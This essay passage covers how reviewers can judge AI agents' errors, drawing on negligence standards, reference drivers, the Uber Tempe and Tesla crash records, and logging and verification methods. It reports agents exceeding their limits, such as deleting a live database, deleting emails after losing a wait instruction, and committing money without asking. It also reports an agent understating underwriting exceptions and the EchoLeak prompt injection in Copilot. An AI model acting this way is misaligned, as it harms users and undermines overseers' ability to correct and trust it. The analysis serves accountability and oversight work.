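Some checks are too unreliable to change what the agent should do. Suppose the query misses a real database one time in five, but never mistakes a test copy for a real one. After a reassuring answer, the chance that the database is real is still 0.01/0.96, or about 1.04%. Deleting would then have an expected loss of 10.4, slightly more than stopping. The agent should stop whatever the query returns, so there is no point in running it. If the query missed only one real database in ten, it would be worth running.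 So a reviewer who sees in the log that an agent "verified" its target still has to ask how often that kind of check fails.

This test extends the Hand formula from the Duluth bridge experiment, with the check as the precaution. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute this definition of negligence, and that developers may argue that the usefulness of AI agents outweighs even large risks. The verdict depends on who sets the losses, which should include harm to the database's owner as well as inconvenience to the user. But when a check is easy, the loss estimates can be rough. In the example, deleting without a check is wrong if destroying a real database means a loss above 30, so the verdict would hold even if someone had overstated the damage thirtyfold.

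The 95% probability matters more. Suppose the agent had been 99.95% sure. By its own estimate, the expected loss was 0.5 from deleting and about 1 from checking, so deleting was the right choice. But if the evidence in its context supported only 95%, judging the agent by its own estimate would excuse its overconfidence. The honest-belief test under which Rendulic was acquitted has this weakness, so the probability has to come from a reference decision-maker who reads the same information.

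### Present but not usable

How much that reader could learn from the information depends on their abilities. Standard information theory, which Claude Shannon founded, ignores this. Under that theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that takes the reader's limits into account, called V-information, where V is the set of ways of predicting that the reader can use.

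Let Y be the fact in question and X the evidence. Each method f in V gives a probability f[x](y) to the answer y after seeing the evidence x. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

The usable information is the amount by which the evidence reduces this uncertainty, where ∅ means no evidence:

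I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose half of a company's databases are real, and each has a twelve-digit serial number. The real ones are those whose number leaves an even remainder when divided by 97. Someone who knows this rule but hasn't seen a database's serial number has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is real. A program that can divide removes all of that uncertainty, so it gets 1 bit of usable information from the number. A person who can't do the division in their head still puts the odds at 50% and gets 0 bits. A model that does the division unaided, is right 90% of the time, and gives each answer 90% confidence gets about 0.53 bits. By Shannon's measure, the serial number contains the same 1 bit for all three.

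The model could also send the number to a calculator. In Shannon's theory, no calculation can add information, but Xu and colleagues show that one can add *usable* information. A reviewer can therefore treat a calculation much like a query. If the answer could be worked out from the context, the agent should have done so whenever that took little enough effort compared with the expected loss it would prevent.

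V-information is an average over many cases, while an incident review usually concerns one. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases and notes that it can be negative, which means the model would have done better to ignore the evidence. Suppose a model would assign a 50% probability that an unnamed server is real, but only 10% after seeing that it is called "test-01". If the server is real, the name's value is about −2.3 bits. A reviewer who lists only the clues that pointed to the truth would miss this and judge the model as if nothing had misled it.

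A long context can also make information harder to use. Salle and colleagues cite earlier findings that models underuse material in the middle of a long context, and that they perform worse as the context grows even when it contains the relevant facts. A network may also encode a fact internally in a form too tangled for its later stages to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes such a representation as high in total information but low in usable information.

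The verdict depends on what belongs in V, which is still an open question. If V includes every possible computation, the model is at fault for not breaking a code. If V includes only what this model did on this occasion, then anything it missed was unusable, and it can never be at fault. A larger V can never leave the reader more uncertain, so more errors will generally count as avoidable when the model is compared with a more capable decision-maker. The standards that regulators, companies and lawyers have proposed all lie between these extremes.

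### A careful human driver

Road safety regulators have gone furthest in defining a reference decision-maker numerically. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's help, and it prohibits them from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Manufacturers and authorities can decide what is preventable by simulating a "competent and careful human driver" in the same situation. If the simulated driver also crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable by human standards.

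The regulation offers two such simulated drivers. The simpler one responds only by braking. It notices another car cutting in once that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, since cars normally wander that far. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds more to brake fully, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, the driver's own car travels about 19 metres before it begins to slow down. The other driver anticipates collisions and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at up to 4 metres per second squared and in an emergency at up to 6. Its reaction time is also 0.75 seconds.

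This standard excuses a system for any collision that happened too quickly for a human to react. According to the regulation, the system might have prevented some of these collisions. The regulation separately requires the system to avoid any collision it safely can.

The simulated drivers may not be as careful as their name implies. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. One of them generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where they had not, so it would have classed those three collisions as unpreventable. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simulation, because a collection of near-crashes leaves out the drivers who crashed. Even so, it shows that a standard can be precise and still be wrong. A proposed change to the *ADS guidance and interpretation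 document* from UNECE, the UN body behind the regulation, would treat the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no single method would count as better than the others. This is more flexible, but it lets a company help choose the standard it has to meet.

The obvious comparison for the database agent is a careful human engineer, who would very likely have run the query. By that standard, the agent is at fault for the deletion. But the standard may be too lenient about the missed overnight growth, because nobody expects an engineer to read ten thousand lines of output in a minute, as a model can. It would be too strict if the engineer had worked at the company for years and so knew that orders_copy was live, because nobody gave the agent that knowledge. The reference engineer should therefore be a competent newcomer with the same files and permissions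 as the agent.

### An attentive driver who does not exist

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its system with a simulated human driver who never gets tired or looks at a phone. The company calls this model NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used reconstructions of fatal crashes from ten years in Chandler, Arizona, and put each driver in the position of the motorist who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 16 simulated conflicts, NIEON prevented 10 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's system prevented 12 and reduced the risk by 93%.

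Sixteen conflicts is a small sample, and Waymo built both the system and the standard. But NIEON is a stricter standard than a typical driver because it assumes constant attention. In the database case, the equivalent would be a reader who pays full attention to every line of the context, so the file listing's position in the middle of a long log would not excuse the agent for missing it.

However, Waymo explains that NIEON replaces only the tested system's response to a conflict and inherits its behaviour before that. If a car drives too fast into a junction, NIEON starts at the same speed, so the comparison cannot show that slowing down earlier would have prevented the crash. The moment-of-threat rule that the Supreme Court rejected in *Barnes v. Felix* also left out earlier conduct. A reviewer who compared agents only at the last command would excuse an agent that had spent six hours avoiding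 every chance to find out what the database was.

Waymo (2026) has since introduced a broader model, ReD (Reference Driver), with researchers at TU Delft. It simulates how a careful driver updates their beliefs, deals with uncertainty about what others will do and avoids getting into a conflict at all. ReD is closer to what a review of an agent needs, because the agent's best chance to prevent the harm often comes well before the harmful command.

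### A reasonable machine

If machines can outdo people at a task, human standards may be too low for them. A court or reviewer could instead compare the model with other models. This has a practical advantage over the law's reasonable person, whom jurors have to imagine. An investigator can give the same context to ten other models and count how many run the query.

If nine of the ten comparison models run it, the agent that deleted the database did worse than its peers and has little excuse. If none do, the agent is not at fault by this standard, even though every developer may have trained the same mistake into its models. The comparison models also need to date from the time of the decision, since newer ones would set a standard that the agent's developer could not have met.

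*Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) argues that comparing AI only with people sets too low a bar, and that many tasks have too few AI systems to compare only with each other. It proposes a combined standard, under which a system is negligent if it causes injury more often than the average for all humans and machines doing the same task. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes this as a middle way between fault and strict liability that does not require anyone to examine how the system works.

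Suppose people drive 90% of all miles and injure someone 4 times per million miles, while machines drive the other 10% and injure someone twice per million. The combined rate is 3.8, so a machine with a rate of 3 is reasonable because it falls below that. If machines later drive 90% of the miles, the combined rate drops to 2.2, and the same machine is negligent without having changed. One advantage of this standard is that it becomes stricter as safer systems spread. But it judges a record of results rather than a decision. An agent that deletes databases without checking passes if it is lucky often enough. The standard also fails an agent that acted well on everything it could have known if its product line has a poor record.

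*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for how agents are designed. Before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, or has serious financial or legal consequences, the agent must describe what it plans to do and get confirmation. It must also show how uncertain it is, check periodically that it is still doing what the user wanted, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Under the standard, the agent would have had to ask him first.

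Judges and juries can apply this standard without understanding machine learning or estimating the chance that the database was real, because they only have to establish whether the developer built the safeguards. A deletion without confirmation fails the standard even if the agent was 99.99% sure and turned out to be right. If the agent asks and a careless user approves, the agent meets the standard, though Yao concedes that people may get used to approving requests. A confirmation step is only as reliable as the person who answers, and the arithmetic for weak checks applies to people too.

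### The same model under better conditions

Reviewers can also compare the model with itself by shortening the context, giving it time to reason, or restoring something that compaction removed, and then checking whether it still makes the mistake. They can also show the model its own evidence piece by piece, as in the reviews of the 2026 incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues makes this kind of comparison. They asked an agent running an open-weight OpenAI model to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but to do nothing until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the compaction summary had lost the instruction to wait. When the researchers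 repeated that instruction after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

The agent was clearly able to follow the instruction, and losing it accounts for more than half of the violations. The other 13 are harder to excuse, because the instruction was in the context. The summary may still have contributed to them. In one session the researchers describe, it had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, so repeating the rule did not fully restore the original conditions.

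A test that reruns the decision under better conditions must not add new information. Asking the agent "Could this database be real?" makes the danger much more obvious than it was in the original log, so a correct answer would show only that the agent can respond to a hint. A fairer test would present the same facts with less clutter and ask what to do next. Restoring a lost instruction is a special case, because it gives the agent back information it had earlier. This can show that losing the instruction caused the error, but not that the agent should have known better without it.

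Under this standard, the agent is at fault for mistakes it would avoid in good conditions, but not for those it makes even then. This is the most forgiving standard for a bad model, because a model that never recognises a live database is excused for failing to do so. Menlove made much the same argument about his haystack, that he had done his best, and the court rejected it.

Comparing a model with itself is therefore better for finding causes than for deciding whether its conduct was acceptable. That decision needs an outside standard, such as the competent newcomer. If the agent recognises the live database once the file listing is no longer buried, its developer can shorten the context or require a query before every deletion. If it still deletes the database, shortening the context will not help, and nobody should have given it permission to delete anything.

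## What records does such a review need?

A reviewer can show an agent's evidence to a careful newcomer, or to ten other models, only if somebody kept it. Rebuilding it afterwards rarely works, because files change, databases grow, and the agent's unsaved context disappears when the task ends. Two car crashes show how much difference a record makes. After one, investigators could trace, to a tenth of a second, how the software's interpretation of a pedestrian changed. The victims' lawyers in the other case spent well over a year asking for data that the carmaker had on its own servers.

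### The Tempe crash

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman at about 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, well away from any crosswalk. Uber's operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had Uber play back the car's sensor recordings and built a timeline from them.

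| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
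| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of objects of that type. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane, and it assigned no goal to unknown objects. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. The software could have predicted that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of the block, but only after continuously classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

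The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. By then the car could not stop in time without exceeding its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, as its designers had intended.

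This record established what data reached the system and how the system interpreted it. The sensors worked, and the system had data on the woman for more than five seconds, but the software discarded the part that showed she was crossing.

Nearly all of this evidence came from the company under investigation. But the Volvo's factory-fitted modules had recorded some of the same data, such as the car's speed, and the NTSB confirmed that the two sets agreed. The modules covered only 8 to 15 seconds. Uber's data covered the car's whole 39 minutes on public roads, and its inward-facing camera showed that the operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On her first pass along the same road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The modules' data would have suited a moment-of-threat rule, but her conduct before the emergency appeared only in Uber's longer recording.

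A recording can also mislead people about what someone could have seen. In the dashboard video, the woman emerges from darkness about two seconds before the impact, so a viewer might conclude that no driver could have stopped. Investigators who went to the site at the same hour in the following days found much better visibility than the video shows. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Reviewers of an AI agent could instead overestimate what the model could see if they looked at a sharp screenshot when the model had received a shrunken, blurry copy.

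The data also let engineers test whether the crash was avoidable. Volvo simulated it with the car's own emergency braking, which Uber's setup switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The simulated car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber also fed the recorded sensor data into the September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version would have recognised her as a pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

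Volvo's test is the better guide to what Uber should have done at the time because Volvo's braking system was already in the car, even though the test assumed perfect sensors. The success of Uber's September software shows that the sensor data contained enough information to prevent the collision. But Uber's engineers had changed that software after studying the crash, so its success doesn't show that a reasonable developer would have built such software by March.

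Tempe is also an unusually favourable case because Uber's engineers had designed the software to assign each object a classification and a predicted path, so investigators could read its interpretation directly. A language model has no field that records whether it has classified a database as test or live, so a reviewer would have to infer this even from an equally complete record of an agent.

### The snapshot Tesla could not find

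George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. He later said he had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

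After a crash, a Tesla normally compiles a "snapshot" of its data and sends it to the company, which can turn it into a video of what the car detected and planned. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and began asking for this data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its index under the car's identifiers and that the car had never sent a snapshot. In October 2024 the plaintiffs' experts recovered the full snapshot from the car's computer, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept, and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida wrote in its *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) that Tesla had the snapshot "on its servers all along".

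The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot, and Tesla called its failure to find it a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui report that the car had marked its own copy for deletion as a matter of routine, and that a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken action to delete the central copy. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

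The two sides still disagreed about what the snapshot meant. In the video that the plaintiffs' expert made from it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it proved the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Even when a good record establishes what the system detected, people can still disagree about what the system or its driver should have done.

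In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and set its share of the damages at $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the jury. Tesla called the dispute over the data irrelevant when it asked for a new trial, but someone familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably made a big difference.

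When a party disobeys an order to produce evidence, American courts can penalise it by treating the disputed facts as proved against it. They usually reserve the harshest penalties for bad faith. A similar presumption could discourage AI developers from losing logs, but it would penalise the company without establishing anything about the model. If a developer loses the log of a deletion, a reviewer can't infer from the loss whether the agent had seen a warning.

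The plaintiffs also nearly lost their only copy. Tesla suggested switching on the car's computer to see what it held, but the plaintiffs' expert witness warned that this could start automatic updates and put the snapshot at risk, so they worked from a forensic copy instead. An agent's records are just as fragile if its software keeps running after an incident, because it may compact the context, overwrite old logs or update the model before anyone makes a copy.

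### What to keep for an agent

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start with the possible causes of an incident and identify the records that would reveal them. Some causes lie in how developers built the system, such as its training data. Others lie in the situation, such as a web page with hidden malicious instructions. The rest are the agent's own errors, which the paper divides into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution.

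A reviewer needs much more than the command in the log. The agent that deleted the live database "orders_copy" may have missed the line in the file listing that showed the database growing overnight. It may have read the line without connecting it to live customers. It may have made the connection and deleted the database anyway, or it may have meant to delete a different database and written the wrong name. The command would be identical in all four cases.

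The table below combines what Ezell and colleagues recommend with what a review of an agent's information set requires.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including the system prompt, user messages and tool results | Was the warning in the context? |
| The model's raw reasoning | What did it write about the warning before it acted? |
| Every output and command | What did it do, and what did it check first? |
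| Compaction summaries and the text they replaced | Did a summary lose an instruction, and what wrote the summary? |
| Exact versions of the model and the surrounding software | Which system should a reviewer rerun or test? |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | How often would the model do this with the same context? |
| Permissions and available tools | Which checks could it have run? |
| The state of files and tools at the time | What would a check have revealed? |
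| Timestamps and identifiers | Did the warning arrive before the action, and which agent acted? |

Reviewers need the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, because a single sentence in it can change what counts as careful behavior. For example, telling an agent that every system it encounters is part of an exercise gives it a reason to treat a real server as a fake one.

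What a log shows depends on where in the system it is recorded. Ordinary code, known as scaffolding, connects an agent's model to its tools by assembling the model's input and carrying out the model's commands. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding does not show it all the error messages. A log of the tool's output would contain every message and make the agent look careless, and only by comparing it with a log of the model's input could a reviewer see which messages were missing. They therefore recommend storing the inputs and outputs of each component separately.

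To assess constructive knowledge, a reviewer needs records of the agent's permissions and the state of its tools. To decide whether the agent should have queried orders_copy, the reviewer has to establish that its account could run queries and what the query would have returned at that moment. By the time of the review, the database no longer exists. Even if someone restores it, the backup may date from the night before, so the query would make the database look less active than it was. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. Those records won't show what a check the agent never made would have returned, so the software could also save the target's state just before carrying out an irreversible command.

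Version records are easy to neglect, because many companies rent a model over the internet and the supplier can update it. A reviewer who reruns the case a month later may unknowingly test a different model. The review also needs a record of the sampling settings, because each action is one draw from a range of possible actions. An agent that would delete the database 98 times in 100 has a different problem from one that would do so twice in 100, and telling them apart requires running the same version repeatedly under the same settings.

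Ezell and colleagues apply their method to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the recipient doing anything. The public notices described the attack and reported that Microsoft had fixed it, but they didn't show whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had identified it as untrusted and decided to comply anyway. Such a decision would be much more worrying than an error of understanding.

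To distinguish them, Ezell and colleagues want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences. They acknowledge that written reasoning does not always reflect what produced an action, so even these records might not be enough. Some investigators may also want the model's internal state, which developers can sometimes recompute from the original weights and a complete record of the inputs.

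### A simulation of missing logs

Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, tried to quantify the value of better records. Lim simulated 1.35 million cases in which an AI agent handled disputed payments, for instance by recommending that a bank hold or release the money. The simulation varied what the company using the agent could see and control. When the agent failed badly, the program checked whether the available evidence was enough to reconstruct what had happened.

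Diagnosis succeeded in 0% of failures with no logs of the agent's inputs and outputs, 37% with partial logs and 79% with complete logs. Knowing the model version made an even bigger difference. Diagnosis succeeded in 5% of failures when the supplier could change the model without notice, 83% when it announced changes and almost 100% when the version was fixed.

These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. No investigator examined any logs, and no real agent failed. The results largely follow from Lim's own rule for how much evidence was enough, and Lim warns readers not to treat them as estimates for a real payment system. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of logs, because Lim chose only 20 of the possible combinations of access, and the cases with poor logs may have differed in other ways.

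Only a modest conclusion remains, which is that even complete logs of inputs and outputs can leave some failures unexplained. A more convincing test would take real incidents with known causes, remove parts of the records and ask investigators who don't know the causes to find them. Researchers could then measure which missing records make the cause hardest to find, and how often investigators confidently pick the wrong one. A wrong diagnosis may be worse than none, because the developer then changes something that was working and puts the agent back to work with the original fault still there.

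### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most general legal rules on these records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. These duties were originally due to apply to uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for those uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

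"High-risk" is a legal category, and it does not cover every system that can do serious damage. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) lists recruitment, education, biometric identification and migration among the covered areas. An agent that tidies a shop's databases would probably fall outside all of the covered areas, so these articles would not require anyone to log what it did.

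Even a covered system could comply without keeping everything a reviewer needs. Article 12 describes the purposes of logging, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates, but it specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. A regulator might accept a log that gives only the time of each action, the command and whether it succeeded. Such a log would show that the agent deleted orders_copy at 10:42, but not whether the model had information about the overnight growth in its context or how it interpreted that information. Without knowing what was in the context, a reviewer couldn't say whether the deletion was reasonable.

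ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging events in AI systems, is meant to make such records more consistent. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A common format would help investigators compare logs from different companies, but a log can follow the format and still omit a tool result that affected the decision.

Cars have more specific rules. UN Regulation No. 157, which also defines the simulated careful driver, requires a recorder in cars with automated lane-keeping. It records events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre or detecting a collision. This helps establish whether the human or the software was driving. But such a recorder in the Tempe car would have contained almost nothing about why the software failed. The NTSB needed Uber's much more detailed development data to find the reclassifications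 and the discarded history.

The six-month minimum is also short compared with the time lawsuits take. Benavides Leon's family sued almost two years after the crash, and their experts recovered the snapshot five and a half years after it. A rejected job applicant may take months to suspect that an AI system was responsible. The law can require longer retention in particular sectors, and a company that expects a lawsuit may have to preserve evidence, but neither rule can restore a deleted log.

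Punzi and colleagues explain that a company building a high-risk system on another company's model bears the final responsibility for compliance, even when the supplier holds much of the technical information. Lim notes that such companies can often secure logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls by contract but rarely get the model's internal traces. Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under a company's control, so a recruiter could meet its own duty without seeing the reasoning behind a rejection. Applicants may have a separate legal right to an explanation, but that doesn't oblige anyone to keep the raw reasoning.

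Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which committed developers to report the events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable". A developer that never logged the inputs may be able to reconstruct little, and so have less to disclose. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a logging duty, or it gives developers a reason to keep fewer records.

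### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Storage is the weakest objection, at least for text. Suppose an agent calls its model 500 times during a task, and its context grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. Saving the whole context at every call would store about 25 million tokens, or roughly 100 megabytes of English text, nearly all of it repeated. If the software saves only what each call adds, it stores about 100,000 tokens, or 0.4 megabytes, and a reviewer can still rebuild the context at any step. When compaction replaces the context with a summary, the software has to save that summary as a new starting point. Screenshots and video take up far more space, and a large developer has to store records for millions of tasks. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for riskier work, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

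Privacy is a more serious problem. An agent that sorts a user's inbox has messages from the user and everyone who wrote to them in its context, and a complete log copies them all. The more useful the log is to a reviewer, the more harm it can do if stolen. Ezell and colleagues propose that the incident report include a redacted version and that the developer keep the full log for a limited period, or longer if an investigation needs it. They note that, as of 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing, and incidents involving them may be impossible to investigate unless they keep their own logs.

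Redaction can also remove evidence the review needs. If an agent attacked a hospital's server, the hospital's name in a web address may have been the clearest sign that the server was real. Blanking out every name to protect patients would remove that sign, and a reviewer might then excuse the agent. It is safer to redact only what the public sees and let a few investigators read the original under confidentiality rules.

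Controlled access also answers much of the concern about trade secrets. Developers may not want competitors to read their system prompts or scaffolding, and few would hand over their weights. That is a good reason to limit who reads the records, but developers should still keep them. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators could work on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection to the model. There is a precedent in the Tempe investigation, where the NTSB group that examined the automation included managers from Uber and Volvo, who understood the technology and had an obvious interest in the findings. The NTSB published the timeline and the design decisions behind it, which let outsiders follow its reasoning without Uber's source code.

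### Can anyone trust the log?

The company that keeps the records often stands to lose from them. An agent with broad permissions on a server might also be able to edit its own log, by accident or otherwise, so the logging software should run somewhere the agent can't write to.

Engineers can make later changes detectable with a hash function. This is a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change in the text produces a completely different one. Each entry's fingerprint also takes in the one before it:

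h(n) = H(h(n−1), r(n))

Here r(n) is the nth entry in the log, H is the hash function and h(n) is the new fingerprint. If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 10,000, every fingerprint from the 40th onwards stops matching. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so it has to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider at regular intervals. The outsider can then check that the log is unchanged without having read it, which helps protect privacy and trade secrets.

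A deposited fingerprint can also prove that a record once existed. An automatic message served a similar purpose in the Tesla case. Thadani and Siddiqui report that the plaintiffs' expert found a message on the car's computer in which Tesla's headquarters confirmed receiving the snapshot. Without that message, it would have been much harder to disprove Tesla's statement that the snapshot had never arrived. An agent's user could keep the same kind of receipt for each session.

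But a fingerprint can't restore a deleted log or show that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it. If the scaffolding never recorded half of a tool's output, every fingerprint will still match. The best protection against that is a second record from a separate system, such as the data from the Volvo modules in Tempe or, for the deleted database, the database server's own log of who connected and what they ran.

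## Must the model's internal state be reconstructed?

Even a complete and trustworthy log contains only what the model read and wrote, not the numbers it computed in between. Any recognition of a warning would have to be somewhere in those numbers. Whether a reviewer needs them depends on the verdict.

### What the inputs can settle

The log alone shows whether the agent had the line about overnight growth available when it deleted orders_copy. A careful newcomer reading the same log can judge whether the agent should have made a query because of that line. Neither answer requires knowing what went on inside the model.

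*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this kind for business decisions. In its example, a company applies to insure commercial property worth $8.2 million, and a program finds three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. An agent reduces these to "one material issue" and recommends accepting the application. The reviewing software rebuilds the case from an append-only log, without calling the model again. The summary contradicts the three recorded exceptions, whatever the agent's internal state was. If the log had kept only the summary, nobody could have checked it against those exceptions. The software can't tell whether a well-supported assessment is wrong, so that question goes to a person.

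The inputs don't show whether the agent registered the warning and deleted the database anyway. A court would call that actual knowledge and usually treat it as worse than carelessness. The fix would also differ, since shortening the context would probably help only if the agent had overlooked the warning.

| Question | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Was the warning in the context? | The recorded inputs |
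| Should the agent have acted on it? | The inputs and a reference decision-maker |
| How often would this model do the same? | The inputs, the same weights and settings, and many reruns |
| Had the model registered the warning when it acted? | The internal state at that moment and a way to read it |

### Recomputing the state instead of storing it

Storing the internal state of every task would be absurdly expensive. Take a model with 80 layers, in which each layer passes on a list of 8,192 numbers for every token, at two bytes per number:

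80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

A context of 100,000 tokens would need 131 GB, not counting anything the model computes within each layer. The tokens themselves take up about 0.4 MB, less than 1/300,000 of that.

A developer can recompute the model's entire internal state, because the same weights, context and arithmetic always produce the same numbers. To do this, the developer feeds the recorded context and output back through the model. No random draws are needed, because the record already contains every token. The recomputation is also faster than the original run, because the model can process all the tokens together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times.

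A reviewer can reconstruct the model's internal state only if someone kept the raw reasoning. Suppose an agent wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the command that deleted a database, but the log contains only a 100-token summary. The model's state at the moment of the command depended on all 2,000 tokens, so feeding in the summary produces a different state. Some agent software also drops old reasoning from the context between steps, and the reviewer then has to drop it at the same points.

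A developer can make the recomputation checkable with almost no overhead. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes storing a hash of one list of numbers from the model's last layer, taken at the end of a long text. Those numbers depend on nearly everything the model computed earlier, so a later recomputation that gives the same hash has almost certainly recovered the original state.

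But a match does not prove that the model wrote the text. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a dishonest company could invent some text, such as a paragraph of innocent reasoning for an agent, run it through the model and store fingerprints that match perfectly. They propose recording the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. With the same seed, a trusted copy of the model picked the same token more than 98% of the time, so a paragraph written by someone else would contain far too many mismatches.

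### Why the same input can give different output

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so two runs on the same context should produce the same text. In practice they often differ, because rounding differences in the computation can change which token scores highest.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds up a huge number of terms, and the order of addition affects the last digits of the result.

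The order varies because servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. An agent's output can therefore depend on how busy the server was. In Cankaya's experiments, only the size of the batch mattered, not what the other users had written.

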